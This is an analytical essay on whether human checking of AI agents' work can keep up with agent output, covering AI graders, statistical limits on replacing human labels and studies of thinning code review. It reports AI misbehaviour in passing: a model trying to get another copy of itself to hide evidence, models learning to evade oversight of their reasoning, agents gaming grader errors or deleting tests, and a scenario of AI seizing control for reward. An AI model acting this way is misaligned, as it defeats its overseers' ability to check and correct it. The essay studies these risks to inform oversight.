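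METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. OpenAI had not trained against the model's written reasoning, a practice that might have taught the model to hide its intentions there. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since it may have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says that testing a model before release cannot show whether it behaves better or just hides its misbehavior better, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

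### Grading work that has no test

When no test exists, a developer can use an AI grader. OpenAI trained one on GDPval to compare two products as the benchmark's experts would. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the grader agreed with experts in 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other in 71%. If an expert identifies the better product 82% of the time and the grader's errors are independent of the experts' errors, the grader identifies it about 75% of the time. The grader is much faster and cheaper than an expert, but OpenAI does not regard it as a full substitute and does not provide its results for every task.

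A majority vote of three such graders would be right 84% of the time, slightly more often than one expert, if their errors were independent, but graders built on the same model probably share many errors. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 make ten attempts at each task in a benchmark of banking, law and consulting work. When all ten attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When they differed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%. Voting therefore discards many correct answers and cannot fix a mistake that appears in every attempt.

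In VeriHarness, a model attempts a task several times and then checks its own work claim by claim. Where the attempts differ, one process looks for evidence in the task's files. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a report must include a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft, and a third takes 120 million from the final report. The version history shows that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right. A separate process tries to refute the claims all the attempts share. In the example, all three give the figure in dollars, but the source data are in euros. The model then reviews both sets of findings without seeing the earlier conversations, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

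This raised the average score across five benchmarks by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Opus 4.8, compared with a single attempt. Choosing the best attempt without correcting it accounted for 4.4 and 4.1 of those points. A simpler checker with the same files and tools achieved about half the gain from selection, so access to evidence was not enough without guidance on what to look for. The guidance came from a library of common faults and ways to test for them. A version of the library that the model built from its own failures on practice tasks did better than the first version, which people wrote.

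The model could learn from those failures only because a grader identified its mistakes, and on the banking, law and consulting tasks that grader relied on criteria written by experts. Several of the benchmarks also use AI graders for the final scores, so part of the measured gain depends on AI grading too. Still, the cost is encouraging, at a little over $100,000 for the project's roughly 26,000 attempts, or about $4 each. Ten attempts cost as much as 26 minutes of an expert's time at Mercor's average rate, not counting the cost of checking them.

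Using an AI grader's verdicts as rewards is riskier than using them to pick the best of ten attempts. Random errors tend to average out over many runs, but training will teach an agent to exploit consistent ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several consistent errors, including sensitivity to prompt wording and answer order, and notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat AI verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections. If a grader scores confident summaries too highly, the agent will learn to write them, even if it has no information that a grader exists, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well.

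### How many human labels a grader can replace

To find out how far to trust an AI grader, people have to judge some of the same runs. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a grader by its true positive rate, the share of bad outputs it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of good outputs it flags by mistake. If r is the real failure rate, then

share flagged = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × r

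Suppose a grader flags 90% of bad runs and 10% of good ones, and 20% of runs are bad. It will flag 26% of all runs, so a developer that counted every flagged run as bad would overstate the failure rate by six percentage points. A developer that knows both error rates can calculate the true rate of 20% from the 26%.

However, the error rates come from human labels, and a small set of labels gives only rough estimates. With 100 human labels and no grader, the standard error on a 20% failure rate is 4 percentage points. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, adding 10,000 verdicts from this grader lowers it only to 3.8 points. Prediction-powered inference, a method that makes fuller use of the grader's verdicts, would lower it to about 2.7 points, equivalent to having 214 human labels. Feng and colleagues also show that with a poor enough grader, their method does worse than using the human labels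 alone.

A developer also has to keep collecting labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction worked out for one model may not hold for another. Each round of training changes the model, which may have learned to make mistakes that the grader misses. Labels collected last month may therefore make the grader seem more reliable than it now is, and new labels have to come from tasks as long as those the agent now attempts.

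Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the grader's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were even smaller.

For verdicts of right or wrong, a short calculation shows where the factor of two comes from. With an unlimited supply of free AI verdicts, the best linear correction reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of

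1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth. Suppose the agent succeeds at a share θ of its tasks and the grader's verdicts are right equally often. The correlation is highest when the grader catches every failure and makes all its mistakes by rejecting good work. It then flags twice as many runs as really failed, and half of its flags are wrong. In this best case, the factor works out at 2θ, which approaches 2 only if the agent almost always succeeds.

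| Agent's success rate | Human labels still needed, at best | Delay at b = 1 | Delay at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | None | None |
| 80% | 63% | 2.4 months | 4.9 months |
| 95% | 53% | 3.3 months | 6.7 months |
| Close to 100% | 50% | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

The delays assume a 3.6-month doubling time. Halving the labels delays the crossover by D / b months, which would move it from February to June 2027 in the worked example. But a grader that is only as accurate as the developer's agent would not help a developer training at the 50% time horizon, because it would be right half the time, which is no better than chance.

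Judging is often easier than doing, so a grader may well be more accurate than the agent, in which case the limit does not apply. Even then, the grader can save few expert labels. If wins and losses are equally common, the 66% agreement between GDPval's grader and the experts corresponds to a correlation of 0.32, which would save only about 10% of the expert labels needed to estimate a model's win rate. Using a second expert as the grader, at 71% agreement, would save just 18%, so much of the difficulty comes from disagreement among the experts.

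Dorner and colleagues' result concerns estimating a model's average performance without bias. A developer could still train an agent on AI verdicts without any human labels, but would then have no unbiased measure of whether the agent was improving or only getting higher scores from the AI grader.

### Waiting to see how the work turns out

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that the difficulty of evaluating AI work could slow automation in many fields, which gives companies a strong reason to solve the problem. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that most work does not need skilled evaluation, because failures eventually show up in the results. If an agent deletes tests instead of fixing the code, the program fails and people notice. A company that hires a poor head of marketing eventually notices the lack of new customers. Byrnes made an exception for work whose failures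 come late and are catastrophic, such as designing bridges, and he included AI alignment research in that category.

Carlsmith had anticipated this reply and noted that training on real-world results can be slow, because each result arrives only after the work has had its effect, and that there may be few results to learn from. Byrnes was not persuaded. People reached the moon without first training on moon landings, and he argued that a capable agent that wants a reward will likewise work out how to earn it. He imagined giving such an agent $100,000 and promising a reward if it turned the money into $1 billion. The person in charge would withdraw the money, then wait a year to look for lawbreaking or other misconduct before giving the reward.

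Carlsmith's concerns are serious if the developer wants to train the agent on the results. At the newly reported rate, agents' time horizon would grow tenfold during the year's wait, so the results would describe a model that the developer had probably replaced. A thousand ventures with $100,000 each would tie up $100 million, fifty times the budget for judgements in the worked example. Business results also depend heavily on luck, so a developer would need many of them to tell a good strategy from a lucky one.

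Byrnes's proposal avoids much of this because it uses the reward to motivate an agent that can already plan. The disagreement is therefore about whether agents can learn to carry out very long projects by training on shorter ones. Yu and colleagues' experiments support this only for tasks up to twice as long as those in training, and Greenblatt's software projects support it where the agent can test its own work. If Byrnes is right more generally, agents' abilities could keep growing long after people can no longer check their work.

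That would make the loss of human checking more dangerous. Byrnes expects that rewarding AI systems for eventual human approval will produce enormous profits until the systems take control to secure more reward. A developer could not correct that failure by giving a low score afterwards. Less dramatic faults can also escape this kind of grading for years. A program with a security hole works well until someone finds the hole, and by then the developer may have trained several newer generations of the model.

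### The work left to people

People still have to choose the tasks and write the criteria for success, including any formal statement for a computer to check. This work depends on the number of different tasks rather than the number of runs, so it takes much less effort than checking every run, but longer tasks usually have more requirements to write down. Developers also have to revise the criteria when agents find ways around them, so writing them once at the start of training is not enough.

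Calibrating AI graders takes fewer human judgements than grading every run, but each judgement still takes the full checking time. In the worked example, having people check only 100 of the 1,000 runs moved the crossover to February 2028. With the largest saving that Dorner and colleagues' limit allows, 50 checks would be enough, which would move the crossover to June 2028. If the developer spent half its expert hours writing tasks and criteria, the crossover would return to February 2028.

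Judging quality where no test exists is the hardest work to hand over, and it is also where models lag most. When Greenblatt tried to automate small AI safety projects, his biggest difficulty was that the agents made poor choices or considered something good when it wasn't. He could often compensate by having them do the project far more thoroughly, though this added low-value work. Greater thoroughness can't fix an AI grader that mistakes weak research for good, because the grader will keep rewarding that research however many runs it reads.

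## Whether human review is already falling behind

If agents' work is growing faster than the time people have to check it, review should already be getting less thorough where AI does much of the work. Software is the best place to look, because companies record who reviewed each change and when. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, and a colleague normally reads each one before merging it into the product.

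### A company that ordered its output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and 196,212 of their pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with that of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

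The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own AI use. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers cannot tell how much of it also came from AI.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The table shows how the company handled the extra work. Its last column multiplies the change in each share by the 3.1-fold growth in volume.

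| Review received | Share before | Share after | Approximate growth in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% | 3 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% | 14 times |

There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, and on average each commented on about as many pull requests as before but silently approved twice as many. The medians that He and colleagues report show the same pattern, with the typical reviewer commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout while silent approvals roughly doubled. Automated review replaced some human review as well as adding to it.

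A reviewer who approves a pull request without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, so comments are only a rough measure of attention. But the waiting times also suggest a shortage of reviewers. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. Company-wide waits fell in 2026, mainly because fewer pull requests went through this kind of review.

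N × C outgrew B because N tripled, without the work having to become too long for anyone to check. Human review declined gradually rather than stopping on a particular date. Reviewers gave the extra work less attention, and a growing share of it got no human review. A training developer that passes its crossover date may see a similar decline, which would be easy to miss without records of how people spend their reviewing time.

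### Few reversals so far

The company's product did not get visibly worse. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

This is decent evidence that thinner review did not cause a wave of quick, obvious failures, but much weaker evidence that it did no harm. People have to notice a fault before they reverse the change that caused it, and much of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the data ended, because most of the growth came after November 2025. Volume also rose by an average of about 9% a month, so if a faulty change takes three months to cause trouble, dividing reversals by the current month's larger volume understates the fault rate by about a fifth.

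The growth in bug fixes points the other way. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been using cheap AI labour to clear a backlog of old bugs, or repairing new AI-written code. The study had no data from the company's bug tracker, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

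Even if the low rate of reversals is real, it has several possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. Many faults also never lead to a reversal. For example, the poor documentation and missing tests that METR's staff found in AI-written changes can stay in a product for years and slow later work. The researchers say that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

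I lean towards thinking some harm had not yet shown up, but the data are also consistent with automated review being good enough for most changes of this size.

### Open-source AI projects

One company with an unlimited AI budget might be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, 17% of pull requests carried a trace of AI authorship, such as a coding agent's signature. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace.

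Most pull requests still got a human review. For those with no sign of AI use, the rate stayed close to 80% throughout. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, and in June 2026 it was 71%. But the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of pull requests. A few very busy projects with little review probably account for much of the gap.

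Human reviewers' comments fell much more, from about four per thousand lines in early 2024 to 1.8 on code without a trace of AI and 1.4 on AI-written code in June 2026. Larger pull requests explain a good part of this drop. Dividing the published totals gives an average of about 370 lines per reviewed pull request in March 2024. In June 2026 the average was about 600 lines for pull requests without a trace of AI and 770 for AI-written ones. Comments per pull request fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1, and the June 2026 figure was the same for both kinds.

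Reviewers therefore seem to comment about as much on a long pull request as on a short one. If comments tracked checking time, the checking exponent would be close to zero, but only because reviewers were looking less closely at each line. Some of the fall in comments per line may be harmless, since automated tools now catch many small errors before a person looks, and the line counts include machine-generated files that nobody would comment on.

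Bodkin and colleagues separately counted the 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter. They call these fleet accounts, but the definition depends only on volume, and nobody checked whether the accounts were running AI agents. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of merged work rose from 5% to 15%.

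That fall overstates the change in reviewers' habits. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed 44% of fleet pull requests in June 2026, not far below the rate in early 2024. Most of the decline therefore came from newer projects where bulk submissions got little review from the start. Review standards at established projects look fairly stable, but a growing share of the work is happening outside those projects.

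### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Among those who had reviewed code before AI-assisted authoring, 56% said keeping up with review volume had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

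Many also said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. For 35%, this happened at least half the time, and 47% said it happened more often than before AI, compared with 19% who said less often. More than half felt more drained by reviewing. One interviewee said colleagues who submit code "want an approval, they don't want a review".

Some of the change may be sensible. In the survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. If a tool reliably catches small errors, reviewers can skip them, and checking time will grow more slowly than the length of the work. But 40% said they now saw subtly incorrect code more often, while 26% said they saw it less often. A reviewer who looks only at the design is likely to miss such errors.

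About 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing, and most of those who judged its effects thought it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. People with the heaviest loads probably turn to AI first, so this does not show that AI makes it harder to keep up. Newman and colleagues conclude only that using AI for review is not enough by itself. Their survey had a response rate of just 9%, and developers who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond.

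The surveys also suggest why AI-written work can take longer to check than a person's work of the same size. Reviewers used to check a colleague's work less closely if the colleague had a good record, but one interviewee said that every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's would get. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that few rejected AI-written changes on principle. Their willingness to review a change depended on whether a person had explained, tested and taken responsibility for it. When nobody had, the reviewer had to do that work as well.

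A run that an agent produces in training has no human author, so the reviewer cannot ask a colleague why the agent did something and has to work it out from the trajectory or go without an explanation. Estimates based on ordinary code review may therefore understate the time needed to check training runs.

The records differ on how much extra work AI authorship causes. Rahman and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. At the company that doubled its output, AI-written changes needed no more rounds than others of the same size, but took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging.

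Reviewers may also get worse at the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI weakens the skills that supervision requires, because people practise them less and lose track of what the system is doing. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial automation. If it holds for agents, reviewers could take longer over the years to check tasks of the same length. Much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and nobody has followed a group of reviewers for long enough to measure the effect on their speed or accuracy.

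### What the laboratories say about themselves

The companies building the most capable agents also use them most heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company is handing more of its AI development to AI. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, and that Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years earlier. If engineers spent the same total time on review as before, each line would get about an eighth as much review time.

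Anthropic draws a similar conclusion. If its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, the company expects that "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". A company in that position could avoid the bottleneck by no longer having people review everything.

Human review shows some signs of falling behind. Bodkin and colleagues describe a scale of AI adoption published in July 2026 by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny placed Anthropic at the third step, where automated reviews check the work and people step in only by exception, and said it was moving towards the fourth. Bodkin and colleagues also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. Such approval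 could involve anything from a close reading to a single click, as the silent approvals at the software company show.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most useful numbers, and it groups agents' tasks by how long they would take a person. Between January and July 2026, agents succeeded more often in several of these groups. But they still needed a lot of steering, especially on more complex tasks. A person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

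An intervention shows that a person was paying some attention during the task, but not that anyone checked the result. A researcher might read the finished work closely without interrupting the agent, or might interrupt it five times and never read the code. A fall in interventions could mean that agents need less help or that people have stopped watching them.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. If agents worked at human speed and checking took one hour for every seven hours a person would need to do the work, checking everything would take roughly 44% of the staff's time. If agents worked four times as fast, it would take about 1.8 days for every day of staff time available. At the checking ratio of 0.27 from GDPval's first reviews, it would take about 84% of the staff's time even at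 human speed.

Some of this running time, such as failed attempts or watching over experiments, produces nothing that needs checking, so the actual burden is smaller. Still, agents' total running time was below the staff's working time until June, so it must have at least tripled in about two and a half months, doubling every month and a half or faster. If that growth continues for half a year, people will not be able to review everything carefully at any plausible speed or checking ratio. Within laboratories, the amount of agent work is growing faster than task length, which supports Shlegeris's view that volume will limit human checking before task length does.

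### From code review to training judgements

All of this concerns work that people put to use. An AI lab training an agent, by contrast, can choose how many runs people judge, and a sample may be enough. It can also hire reviewers through marketplaces such as Mercor, whereas the software company had to find them among its own developers. Code review could therefore become badly inadequate while a lab still had plenty of expert hours for training.

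Companies have a strong reason to review code they are about to sell, since a fault could lose them customers, but they usually discard the work from a training run. If they accept less thorough review of their own products, they are unlikely to insist on full human checks of training runs.

The two kinds of review are also partly linked. Mitchell and colleagues note that people's interactions with an agent at work can become data for further training. A tired reviewer's silent approval could then count as evidence that the agent did well, and the next model would learn from it.

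Code review records provide little evidence about the checking exponent, because few pull requests are long tasks and nobody recorded how long they would have taken a person. The closest thing to an estimate comes from the software company. After developers adopted AI, their average pull request grew by about 37% and its average time in review by about 12%. Taken literally, these figures give an exponent of about 0.35. But that could be far too low, because time in review includes hours when the pull request was waiting for someone to open it, and reviewers were becoming less thorough over the same period.

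Bodkin and colleagues found that no leading laboratory publishes measurements of whether its staff understand what agents produce. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, without AI help, and halt work that nobody can explain. If people could not explain 10% of such pieces, auditing 22 randomly chosen pieces would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. No laboratory has yet tried such audits, which would begin to measure the limits of understanding that the projection leaves out.

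The published figures on agents' work also leave out how many training runs people examine and how long they spend on each. Four figures would be enough to test the projection directly.

| Figure a laboratory could publish | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Number of training runs that people judged in each round, and their share of all runs | N and the spot-checking rate |
| Median hours per judgement, by task length | Checking time and the checking exponent |
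| Expert hours spent on judging, apart from writing tasks | The evaluation budget |
| Share of verdicts that a slower second review overturned, by task length | Whether the checks were adequate |

The second figure would be the most valuable, and OpenAI is already close to having it, since it sorts tasks by human time. Suppose that judging a five-hour task took one hour and judging a 40-hour task took three. Checking time would triple while task length grew eightfold, so the exponent would be about 0.5. The fourth figure matters because reviewers can always save time by checking less thoroughly. If their verdicts were less reliable on 40-hour tasks than on five-hour ones, the measured exponent would be too low.

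These figures could also prove the projection wrong. Suppose task length grew tenfold in a year while expert hours stayed the same, but people still judged as many runs and second reviews overturned no more of their verdicts than before. Then checking time would not be growing with task length, and longer tasks alone would never bring a crossover.
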